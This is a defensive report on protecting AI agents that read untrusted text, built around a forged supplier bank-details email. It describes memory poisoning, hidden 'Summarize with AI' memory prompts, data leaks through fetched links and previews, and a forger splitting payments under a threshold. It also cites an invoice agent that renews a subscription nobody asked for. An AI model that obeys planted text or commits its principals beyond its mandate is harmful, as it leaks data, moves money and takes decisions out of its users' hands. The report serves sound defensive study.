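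The two studies used different models and tests, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. The gap is most likely because the labels were used for different purposes. Zhan and colleagues' label showed only whether a particular claim could justify a particular call. Liu and Ding used notes to instruct the model to limit the influence of something it had just read while writing an answer, which is harder to do and to check. If so, labels suit information that is dangerous mainly because an agent might act on it, while information that would distort the agent's conclusion is better excluded.

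A reasonable standard for what an agent reads therefore depends more on need than on trust. If the agent needs a text for its task, it should read the text with a label. If it doesn't, leaving the text out loses little and removes a possible cause of error. The gate should also have access to the label, because a model can still ignore it. GPT-5.4 mini made the unauthorised call in 13.4% of cases even when it was given the label and the source.

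Labels also have to be specific. When Zhan and colleagues gave every memory the most restrictive label required for any source in the conversation, unauthorised calls fell to 5.1%, but the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks.

### Why storing is a stricter step than reading

A stored note can affect many tasks, including ones the user has not thought of yet. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the statement as a preference might leak every later invoice.

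Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems by adding attack text to a single tool result and then giving the agent ordinary tasks in new sessions. All five were vulnerable. Before the researchers tuned the text to each system, the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in a later session in 15–46% of runs, depending on the system. Filling the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations beforehand made the attack less effective, but it still worked on four of the five.

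A bad note is also hard to remove without losing good ones. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Malicious content remained in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. When asked to repair a poisoned memory, the agents removed the malicious content in 86.3% of cases, but did so without losing legitimate memories in only 56.1%.

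Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts that 31 ordinary businesses were using to try to plant recommendations in AI assistants' memory. Websites hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The prompts worked better on some assistants than on others. If one succeeds, an executive who asks the assistant to compare suppliers weeks later may get a biased answer without knowing why.

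Outdated notes can do harm even without an attacker. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six notes from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two before making a decision. One note contained a restriction that a newer record had withdrawn. Models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol followed the outdated note about three-quarters of the time, usually because they had used their two checks on other notes. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, found that models also struggle when a later event makes a memory obsolete without contradicting it outright.

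Wrong dates can make the problem worse. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small models (up to 8 billion parameters) an outdated note alongside the current, authoritative value. The largest model followed the note 56 points more often when the note carried the newer date. A memory system that records only when it saved a fact could cause this error on its own, because an old fact saved yesterday would look new.

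An agent should store only notes that have a foreseeable use beyond the current task. Each note should include its source, the source's date, any expiry date and the uses the source can support. Agents should be more cautious about storing procedures than facts. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) identifies procedures as a higher-impact target for attackers because they directly govern what the agent does.

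### Keeping the source's label on a summary

Memory systems rarely save a conversation word for word. A model usually condenses it into short statements and can easily omit their sources. If a third party reports that the user lives in Seattle, the saved note may read "The user lives in Seattle", as if the user had said so.

Zhan and colleagues tested 49 combinations of model and memory-writing instructions and found this error in 48. The other combination avoided it only by saving none of the claims that lacked the user's authority. On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, saved 17.8% in a form that implied more authority than the source had, and saved 8.2% in a form that didn't. About two thirds of the ones they saved had therefore gained authority.

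Zhan and colleagues then added labels to one complete system. A model identified which message each memory came from, and fixed code labelled the memory according to whether the user, the assistant or a tool had produced that message. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero in 350 cases, and the completion rate for legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%.

A summary should keep its source's label even if its wording looks harmless. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a model summarised hostile conversations. The summaries passed a standard toxicity detector, but agents that read them wrote more hostile replies than agents that read summaries of neutral conversations. Cleaning the conversation before summarising it greatly reduced the effect, whereas cleaning the finished summary could leave it in place. The experiment concerned tone,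 but a politely worded summary can also preserve a false claim about a bank account.

The label also has to be saved with the note. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores a document and uses it in a report three days later. Software that keeps labels only during a session can't trace the report back to the document.

### What the agent may remember about Harlow Print

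The agent may remember that a notice arrived, but it should not record as fact that Harlow Print has a new account. Next month, the sentence "Harlow Print's account number is…" would look like something the company had confirmed. A safer note would read: "On 3 March, an email in Harlow Print's name announced new bank details. Nobody has confirmed them. The supplier register lists the old account."

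The note should carry the label of an untrusted outside email because the claim came from one, even though the agent wrote the sentence. The agent may use the note as a reason to ask the employee a question and to recognise the matter if it comes up again, but not to supply an account for a payment or justify an edit to the register.

It is also better for the note to point to the email than to include the new account number. The agent may have to search the mailbox again, but a later session cannot copy the number from memory. Storing nothing would be worse, because when the next invoice arrived, the agent might pay the old account without mentioning the open question, or ask the employee about it again.

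Suppose the employee phones Harlow Print, confirms the change and updates the register. The agent can then replace its note with a record that the employee confirmed new details on that date and that they are in the register. It still has no reason to store the number, since a copy in memory would be out of date as soon as Harlow Print changed banks again.

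## How much evidence an action needs

The emailed notice gives the agent enough reason to ask the employee about Harlow Print's bank details, but not enough to send £1,840 to a new account. How much evidence an action needs depends on how likely the evidence is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do. A developer therefore has to work out how serious an action's consequences could be before deciding how much evidence to require for it.

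### What makes an action consequential

Consequential actions range from a thumbs-up on a web page to a bank transfer, so a gate needs a way to grade them.

*Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) grades actions by possible loss. Its gate is meant for agents that manage servers and databases. The gate applies its strict checks to an action only if the worst possible loss, however unlikely, would reach a threshold the company has set. If nobody has modelled what an action might do, the gate must treat it as serious or refer it to a person.

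The gate then rates the risk in six ways: how severe the harm would be, how widely it would spread, how hard it would be to reverse, how uncertain the gate's view of the system is, how many dependencies the action involves and how plausible a bad outcome is. In He and Yu's method, the gate does not add these ratings up. One action counts as riskier than another only if it rates at least as high on all six, so some pairs of actions cannot be ranked. A temporary change to a website with 10,000 customers affects more people than the Harlow Print payment but is easier to reverse, so the two actions may need different evidence.

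These ratings do not record where an action's effects go. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) adds ten facts about the boundary an action crosses, including the type of destination, who can see it, who owns it, whether the agent is using a company or personal account, and whether the data is sensitive. An agent might use the same command to copy a supplier list to the company's private storage and to a public page, but only the public copy is a disclosure.

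In a test on 96 recorded actions, Wang's gate chose the right treatment every time, from allowing an action to blocking it. Without the boundary facts, its accuracy fell to 87.5%, and the share of actions it sent to a person fell from 29.2% to 16.7%. The perfect score means little because the test cases are private and follow the same categories as the gate. The drop in accuracy is more informative because it shows that the gate could not identify some risky actions from the type of operation alone.

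### What it takes to undo an action

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Claude, which did the classifying, judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as an email to a customer. But the remaining actions differ a good deal in how anyone could undo them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions into five classes:

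| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading the supplier register |
| Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Cancelling an order for a fixed fee |
| Hard to recover | Another person's help or open-ended effort | Removing a colleague's access to a system |
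| Irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Emailing private data to a stranger |

An action is restorable only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, whoever took the action can put that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Disclosure always counts as irreversible under the last condition, because deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it.

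Even successfully restoring a file can do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a colleague edit it afterwards, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A more careful procedure merged the two versions when the edits were in different paragraphs and left the file alone when they were on the same line.

Assigning a class also requires judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with an AI system's help, he agreed with the draft classification for only 75 and put 67 in a higher class. The choice of class depended largely on whether an outsider might have seen the change and who would have to repair it.

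*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that only changes to the tools or the order of work, not a better model, can make a given action easier to undo. For example, if the company's payment tool held every transfer for a day before releasing it, the employee could easily cancel a mistaken payment to Harlow Print.

### Harmless-looking requests, drafts and notes

An agent sends information even when it only fetches a web page. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the site receives the full address the agent requests, and that sites commonly log these addresses. If planted text leads the agent to open an address that ends in the company's account number, the site's owner can read the number in the log. He and Yu therefore do not treat read-only operations as automatically low-risk. OpenAI's safeguard, Safe Url, checks for requests that would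 pass information from the conversation to a third party. When it finds one, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

A draft is harmless only if nothing reacts to it. If the draft is in a private folder, the employee can correct or delete it. If it is in a shared chat, the chat program may fetch a preview of any link in the text. Willison (2024) described how an attacker could use this to steal data by getting a chatbot to post a link with private information in its address. Fetching the preview sends that information to the attacker's server before anyone clicks.

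An agent can also destroy a draft by closing a browser tab. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. "Close tab" therefore has no fixed class, because the result depends on the browser and on how the page stores its text.

A memory write is restorable only until an agent acts on the note in a later session.

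### Chains of steps

Reading the supplier register discloses nothing, and searching the web usually discloses nothing important. But if an agent reads the register and then puts an account number from it in a search, the two steps together disclose that number irreversibly.

Waghmare and Sufi address this by tracking the session. Once the agent has read data, their gate treats any call that could send information out as irreversible, unless its destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to 2,158 recorded runs from AgentDojo and a customer-service test suite. They could identify the harmful call in 29 successful attacks. Their rule would have stopped all 29 for approval, while a rule that stops only writes would have stopped 18. The other 11 were caught because their rule treats web retrieval as a way for data to leave. In 1,209 ordinary runs, their rule required 1,904 approvals,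 nine more than the simpler rule.

Another approach, from *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), scores each step from 0 to 1 for how well the agent could undo it and gives the whole plan the lowest of those scores. One irreversible step makes the whole plan count as irreversible. This approach would still miss the register search if each step looked harmless on its own. Anthropic's 0.8% figure could miss such cases too, because Claude judged every call separately.

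The order of the steps matters too. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that an early irreversible action can limit the corrections available later. If the Harlow Print agent pays before comparing the account with the register, it can only report any mistake it finds.

A gate that refused every irreversible action would stop the agent from ever paying an invoice. Kang and colleagues' gate refused calls that scored below 0.8. Average task scores improved in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of work, and in retail they fell for five of the six models. Reversibility classes also leave out the amount at stake. A £12 payment and a £1,840 payment may be equally hard to reverse, but the larger one needs more evidence.

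### Acting or declining

A calculation of expected loss takes the amount into account. Suppose an action rests on a premise, such as "this is Harlow Print's account", and the premise is false with probability p. Acting on a false premise costs θ, acting on a true one costs nothing, and declining costs κ either way. The expected cost of acting is then pθ, so acting is at least as good as declining when

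pθ ≤ κ, or θ ≤ κ/p

Suppose one in ten notices of new bank details is wrong, so p = 0.1, and declining costs £5 of the employee's time. The agent should then act only if a mistake would cost £50 or less. A £1,840 payment has an expected loss of £184.

The same evidence can therefore be good enough for one action and too weak for another. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery address that an agent stored 60 days ago. The agent can use the address without checking it when sending routine printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. A reliability score based only on the memory is the same for both parcels, so the agent cannot use that score alone to decide when to confirm the address.

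### When a check is worth its cost

The agent often has a third option, which is to check the premise first. Suppose it can look up Harlow Print's account in an online business directory for £0.50. The directory is right 95% of the time, both when the new number is correct and when it is wrong. The agent pays if the directory confirms the number and declines otherwise. The expected cost works out as follows:

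1. The directory confirms a correct number with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and a wrong one with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. It therefore confirms the number 86% of the time.
2. In the other 14% of cases, the agent declines, which adds an average of 0.14 × £5 = £0.70.
3. The wrong numbers that slip through add an average of 0.005θ.
4. With the fee, the total is £0.50 + £0.70 + 0.005θ, or £1.20 + 0.005θ.

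Acting without a check costs 0.1θ, which is less than £1.20 + 0.005θ as long as θ is below about £12.60. Checking costs less than the £5 for declining as long as θ is below £760. The agent should therefore act below £12.60, check between £12.60 and £760, and decline without checking above £760. These are the expected costs for three payments, with the cheapest option in bold:

| Amount at stake | Act | Check (95% reliable) | Check (99% reliable) | Decline |
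|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | **£1.00** | £1.25 | £1.05 | £5.00 |
| £100 | £10.00 | £1.70 | **£1.14** | £5.00 |
| £1,840 | £184.00 | £10.40 | **£2.88** | £5.00 |

With £1,840 at stake, the largest amount, the agent should decline without paying £0.50 for the check, because it would have to decline whatever the directory showed. Even if the 95% check confirmed the number, the number would still be wrong with probability 0.005/0.86, or 0.58%. The expected loss from acting would then be £10.70, more than the £5 cost of declining.

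With a more reliable check, at 99%, the expected cost of checking is £1.04 + 0.001θ, which stays below £5 until θ reaches £3,960, so the Harlow Print payment becomes worth checking. A perfect check would cost an average of £1.00 for a payment of any size, so the agent would never have a reason to decline without checking.

Wang and colleagues prove the general result for one premise and one check. As θ rises and everything else stays the same, the best choice moves from acting to checking to declining. If the check is too burdensome, there is no range of θ in which checking is best.

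A check has value only if it could change the agent's decision. In the example, a confirmation lowers the probability that the number is wrong from 10% to 0.58%, but a refutation raises it to about 68%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, is still 10%. An agent that would pay in either case therefore gains nothing from checking.

The result of a check must also still be valid when the agent acts. *Before Agents Act* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a switch to a backup database that depends on two checks. One takes six seconds, and the result of the other expires after five. If the agent runs the short-lived check first, its result expires before the slow check finishes. Starting the slow check first avoids this. More reasoning would not help, because the model cannot infer the database's current state from an old reading.

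### AMV-Guard on ToolSandbox

Wang and colleagues built a gate called AMV-Guard based on this calculation. When an agent proposes a consequential action, a language model and a set of fixed rules list the premises the action rests on. A statistical model estimates how likely each premise is to be false, using features such as the age and source of the memory behind it and whether other memories agree with that memory. The gate then runs whichever check has the highest expected value, updates its estimates and repeats. When no further check is worth running, the gate allows the action or declines it. If a check shows that a premise is probably false, the agent can plan again.

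The gate can also look two checks ahead. A single 95% check is useless for the £1,840 payment, but if two independent 95% checks both confirm the number, the probability that it is wrong falls to 0.03% and the expected loss falls to £0.57. In a preliminary test, the gate let through 17.0% of safe actions when it evaluated checks one at a time, and all of them when it could look two ahead.

The main test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents perform tasks such as sending messages and changing settings. The researchers changed facts without telling the agent, so some of its memories were out of date, and made some checks unreliable or unavailable. They ran 640 cases three times, with different random errors in the checks. The static policy in the table has the same information as AMV-Guard but chooses its checks in advance.

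| Policy | Harmful proposals passed | Proposals carried out | Average verification cost | Tasks completed | Raw harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.67% | 100.00% | 0 | 68.23% | 68.75% |
| Check everything | 23.67% | 62.67% | 1.976 | 74.58% | 28.02% |
| Static policy | 0% | 38.83% | 1.843 | 72.34% | 6.82% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 44.17% | 1.219 | 73.91% | 7.03% |

AMV-Guard allowed every safe proposal and no harmful ones, and its checks used 33.9% fewer resources than the static policy's. A policy that checked everything used more resources and still let many harmful actions through because it accepted unreliable results.

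Most of the proposals were harmful by design, so the 44.17% does not indicate a heavy loss of legitimate work. Wang and colleagues left 40 of the 640 cases out of the first two columns. In those cases, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong action, which a check of its memories could not correct. Of the other 600 proposals, 400 were harmful and 200 were safe. AMV-Guard approved all 200 safe ones. In another 65 cases, it stopped the first proposal and approved a later one, bringing the total to 265 of 600, or 44.17%. In 191 cases, the agent finished without acting after it learned that a premise was false, and in the remaining 144 the gate withheld approval.

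Raw harm covers everything the agent did in all 640 cases, including the 40 planning errors. The rate of 7.03% is 45 cases, so at least five must have come from the 600 cases the gate could judge. The zero in the first column covers only the agent's first proposal in each case, so the harm in those cases probably happened after the agent planned again.

The gate also depends heavily on its estimate of p. In a simpler test without replanning, Wang and colleagues replaced the estimates with the raw confidence scores. The gate then ran no checks and passed harmful actions in 65.83% of cases, almost as many as with no gate.

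Even with good estimates, the gate is designed to allow some mistakes. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the actions and memories the same and changed only the size of the loss. The gate ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. It passed harmful actions in none of the high-loss cases but in 64.2% of the medium-loss cases, presumably because it still calculated a lower expected loss for acting than for checking or declining.

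The results also varied with the agent's model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, verification cost fell by 58.9% compared with the static policy, but the agent completed fewer tasks (70.16% instead of 74.79%) and did slightly more harm.

### A weaker result on AppWorld

Wang and colleagues also tried the decision rule in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They transferred only part of the gate. Each action had one combined premise and one combined check, so the gate did not have to identify premises or choose between checks. They ran 100 tasks twice, once with accurate memories and once with outdated ones.

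The gate passed harmful actions in 7.89% of cases, compared with 18.95% when the agent always acted. But it let through only 70.53% of safe actions, and the agent completed 28.0% of its tasks, compared with 35.5% without a gate. The gate used 21.3% less verification than the static policy, which completed slightly more tasks. With only 100 tasks, small differences between the two policies could be due to chance. Because the gate did worse here than on ToolSandbox, its perfect scores there are a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere.

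### Two checks with one source

The calculation for two 95% checks assumed that their errors are independent. Suppose instead that the agent consults two business directories that copy their entries from the same database. The second directory then repeats the first one's mistakes, so after two confirmations the number is still wrong with probability 0.58%. An agent that assumes independence would calculate an expected loss of £0.57 on the £1,840 payment, when the true figure is £10.70, and it would pay when it should decline.

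An agent that looks for the cheapest evidence can easily choose sources that aren't independent. In an example from *Before Agents Act*, a gate requires two independent measurements of how far a backup database has fallen behind. Two monitoring services charge $0.01 each, and a direct query to the database costs $0.10. The two services are the cheapest pair, but both get their data through the same relay, which has stalled. The cheapest valid choice is one service and the direct query, for $0.11.

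*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) measures independence by the smallest number of faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve an action. Suppose an action needs three approvals from five reviewers, and three of the reviewers rely on the same outdated reading. The measure is one, because a single fault could produce all the approvals needed. He and Yu prove that it can stay at one however many reviewers there are. Adding reviewers never raises it if the action still needs only three approvals, since the original three can still approve it alone. To raise it, the company has to give the reviewers separate sources or change the approval rule.

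He and Yu tested this requirement in *Cognitive Admission Control*. Three sources with a shared fault approved a harmful switch to a backup database. A gate that checked the current data allowed the switch in all 30 trials, while a gate that also required approval from at least two sources that didn't share a fault blocked it every time. But they had told the gate which sources shared a fault. In practice, somebody has to find that out, and a shared fault that nobody knows about would defeat the requirement.

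### Evidence that an adversary chooses

All these calculations treat p as a fact about the world that the agent can estimate from experience. Wang and colleagues tested outdated memories, faulty checks and sources that seemed more reliable than they were, but they did not include an attacker, who could change p. Suppose the company has received ten notices of new bank details, one of them wrong, and a forger then sends ten more. Now 11 of the 20 are wrong, so p rises from 10% to 55%, and the most the agent should risk without a check falls from £50 to about £9. The agent would not know that p had risen, because the forger makes the new notices look genuine.

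The forger can also exploit the threshold. If the agent pays anything below £12.60 without a check, 150 invoices for £12 would bring in £1,800. Each payment would pass because the calculation covers only one payment at a time. If the gate gives a claim more weight when several memories agree, the forger can send the same claim in several emails.

A second source does not help if the forger controls it too. Suppose the business directory lets anyone with access to a firm's email account edit its entry, and the forger has taken over Harlow Print's account. The directory will show the forged number. A check that has the same result whether the premise is true or false does not change p. But if the agent still treats the directory as 99% reliable, it will put the risk at 0.11% and the expected loss at about £2, and pay, and the company will lose £1,840. The same applies to a phone number in the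 email, a website it links to or a second email that repeats the claim.

A more cautious estimate of p would have the same weakness if it were still based on things the forger can imitate. He and Yu identify a related problem with scores that add up different kinds of evidence. Enough evidence of one kind can make up for the absence of another, so an action can pass without something it needs. A forged notice might have the right logo, a genuine invoice number and a friendly reference to last month's order, which all make it more believable but don't confirm the account. He and Yu's gate checks each requirement separately, so extra evidence of other kinds cannot make up for one that is unmet.

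For Harlow Print, the requirement would concern provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what influenced it. The agent may pay a new account only if the account number has been confirmed through a channel that the email's sender could not have influenced, however likely the notice is to be genuine. The company can still compare the costs of calling the phone number in the register and leaving the invoice unpaid. If a £12 invoice is not worth a call, the agent should leave it unpaid.

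## Limiting the powers of an agent that reads untrusted text

A gate can require independent confirmation of a new account number only if the system tracks where the number in a payment call came from. A company can avoid the need for this tracking by limiting the agent's powers, for example by giving an agent that reads outside email no way to send money. This is the crudest way to separate reading from acting, but also the easiest to build and check.

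### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The idea is much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) called it least privilege, meaning that every program and every user should have only the privileges needed for the job. This limits the damage from accidents and leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to list what a program may do instead of what it may not. If a designer forgets to permit something, the program fails and somebody soon notices, whereas a missing prohibition goes unnoticed until someone exploits it.

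Many agents break this principle because they act through their user's accounts. If the Harlow Print agent has the employee's login, it can delete emails and edit the supplier register, although it only needs to search the mailbox, read the register and send payments. If it couldn't edit the register, it couldn't get a forged account number past the gate by adding it to the register first. Least privilege doesn't remove its ability to send payments, though, because the job requires it.

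A list of permitted tools also describes a job only roughly. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract nobody asked for.

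A program can also misuse a power it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, on a computer that many customers shared. The operators let the compiler write files in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records.

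Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from both the operators and the customer, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. A narrower permission would have protected the billing records, but a customer could still have named the statistics file, which the compiler needed to write. Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and permits its use. Customers would have to supply a capability for their output file, so they could not direct output to a file for which they had none.

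The Harlow Print agent is in the compiler's position. The employee gives it the authority to pay, a stranger's email supplies an account number, and the payment call combines the two. A rough equivalent of a capability would be a payment tool that accepts only an entry in the supplier register, never a bare account number. A stranger who can email an account number still cannot create a register entry. The agent would also need a way to stop and ask when the register may be out of date.

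### Rules against combining powers

Some powers are most harmful in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, a stranger can write text that gets it to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this attack, because the agent then has no private data to leak, never reads the stranger's text, or has no way to send the data out.

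Willison advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination entirely. This takes care, because a single tool can supply all three parts. One connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public bug reports, access private code and publish proposed changes.

The trifecta concerns only data theft. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete all the company's files does not have the trifecta if it cannot send anything out.

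Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. It applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three requires a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta works through the choices for an email assistant, and the same choices apply to the Harlow Print agent:

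| Property given up | Email assistant | Harlow Print agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads email only from trusted senders | Pays what the employee specifies, but reads no outside email |
| B | Runs in a test environment without private data | Reads invoices, but has no access to the register or the bank |
| C | Writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Prepares payments that someone else sends |

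An agent may also change its pair of properties during a session. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the internet, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it gains access to internal systems. The loss has to be permanent because the untrusted text is still in the agent's context.

Some arrangements that the rule permits are less safe than they look. A trusted sender may forward a forged notice, or an attacker may take over the sender's account. Trusted recipients are a problem too. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that a planted instruction can make an assistant email a colleague to ask for approval of something dangerous. No data leaves the company, but the colleague may well agree because the request comes from the user's own account.

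An agent without property C can still mislead its user. Meta accepts that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answers and counts this among the less serious outcomes. But if the agent states as fact that Harlow Print has a new account, the employee may send the £1,840 there.

The rule also prevents the agent from doing some harmless work unsupervised. Suppose the agent reads the invoice and adds its due date to the employee's private calendar. It has then read untrusted text, used a private system and changed something, so it needs supervision just as it would for a bank transfer. The rule treats each of the three properties as either present or absent, whereas Kim and colleagues treat input trust, access to sensitive data and the power to act as scales. On their scales, an agent that can read one named folder ranks below one that can read everything.

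### Fixed menus, fixed plans and shorter contexts

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the stricter principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They propose six designs that meet it to varying degrees. Three of them, including the dual-LLM pattern, pass untrusted text to a separate model without tools. The other three restrict the agent without adding a separate model.

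In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into an action from a fixed list and never reads the result. A shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct the customer to the page for changing a password. Text in the shop's records cannot steer the model, because the model does not read it. But the developer has to foresee every request. For an assistant that finds and sorts files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that this pattern loses most of the benefit of using a language model. A Harlow Print agent built this way could pay invoices that someone had already entered in the accounts, but it couldn't read a new one.

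The plan-then-execute pattern lets the agent read more. The model turns the user's request into a fixed list of tool calls before it sees any outside data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to a named manager, the plan is to read the calendar and then email that manager. A planted calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says.

Planted text can do more damage when the plan leaves more arguments open. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a plan that allows only commands for finding and moving files. An attacker could still use those commands to put sensitive files on a public network drive.

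For the Harlow Print job, the plan might be to find the week's invoices, look up each supplier and pay. The forged notice cannot make the agent edit the register, because the plan has no step for that. It can still redirect the money if the plan doesn't specify which account to pay, because the model then chooses one after reading the email. If the plan names the account in the register, the £1,840 goes to the old account, and the agent cannot stop to ask about the notice unless the plan allows it.

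Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect email assistants to lose little under this pattern, because untrusted data should rarely affect which actions the assistants take or in what order. This is plausible for a request such as telling regular collaborators about a holiday, although the plan must allow for an unknown number of recipients. It is wrong for an emailed to-do list, because the email determines which actions the user wants.

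The context-minimisation pattern removes text once the agent has used it. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and hides an instruction to offer a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query and deletes the customer's message before the model replies, so the hidden instruction is no longer there to influence the reply.

Deleting untrusted text helps only if what the system keeps is harmless. The Harlow Print agent could extract the amount and the invoice number and then drop the email, which would remove any planted instructions. If it also extracted the new account number, dropping the email would keep the dangerous part of the forgery and remove the evidence of where it came from.

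### Reading and acting in current products

A browser agent reads pages and acts on them with the same few operations, so its developers cannot simply remove a payment tool. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which the browser keeps two lists of sites for each session. The agent may only read sites on the first list, but may also click and type on sites on the second. For example, it could collect ingredients from a recipe site and fill a basket at a grocer's without access to the user's other accounts. A site is added only if a separate checker, which sees no untrusted web content, decides that it is relevant to the task. Google's first version tracked only the sites where the agent may act.

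Lists of sites cannot separate a stranger's text from the buttons on the same page. A webmail page, for instance, contains both the forged notice and the "send" button. Chrome therefore also asks the user before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to pause before payments, purchases and messages.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* goes further, listing actions that the browser agent may not take in any mode, including financial transactions, permanent deletions and carrying out instructions from emails or web content. Claude could therefore read Harlow Print's invoice but not pay it. The ban on carrying out emailed instructions is the hardest to enforce because it requires distinguishing instructions from information.

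According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Claude can now take routine steps without the user approving each one, while a classifier compares each action with the original request. In tests, 3.8% of the strong attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded without added safeguards, and none succeeded when Anthropic added the classifier and software that scans pages for planted instructions. Those results support giving the agent more freedom with ordinary browsing, but they don't cover a forged notice that contains no instructions, so keeping the ban on payments is sensible.

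OpenAI offers settings that remove one part of the trifecta at a time. In the Atlas browser's logged-out mode, the agent uses none of the user's existing cookies, the small files that keep people signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. The agent can still read strangers' pages and act on them, but not through the user's accounts.

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, removes most outside channels. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT then reads only stored copies of web pages, so it sends no live request that could carry private data to an attacker. The setting also turns off agent mode and deep research. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that planted text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI recommends the setting for people with unusually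 high security needs, which is reasonable given how much it removes.

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, an agent can read and request changes but can't make them. It writes a structured request, for example to post a comment, and a separate job with the necessary permission carries it out, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*. By default, everything in one of GitHub's automated jobs shares the same access, so a misled agent could reach passwords and contact any server, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026).

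GitHub points out that even a fully compromised agent cannot directly change the code under this design. It may still do so indirectly, because the owner can set the second job to publish text or merge code automatically. An attacker who controls the request can then get code merged unless the second job's checks catch it. The design also makes some legitimate work awkward, because the second job runs only after the agent has finished. SSW's *Chain agentic workflows together* therefore advises developers to put any step that depends on an earlier change in a separate workflow.

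### Preparing a payment without sending it

The Harlow Print agent can work similarly. It reads the email and the register, then prepares a payment request with the supplier, amount and invoice number. It has no login for the bank, so the employee or a separate payment program has to send the money. The company must also make sure prepared payments do not go out automatically, for instance in a nightly batch.

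Saltzer and Schroeder called this arrangement separation of privilege. If two people or programs hold separate keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. The second key adds little if the forged notice deceives both holders. The request should therefore use the account number in the register and show the emailed number only as an unresolved question. A payment program could also refuse any account not in the register.

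### Why limits on a whole session block harmless work

These rules apply to everything an agent does after it reads untrusted text, because anyone who gets malicious text into a model's context should be assumed to control all its later output, including its tool calls. Willison (2025) makes this argument in a commentary on *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

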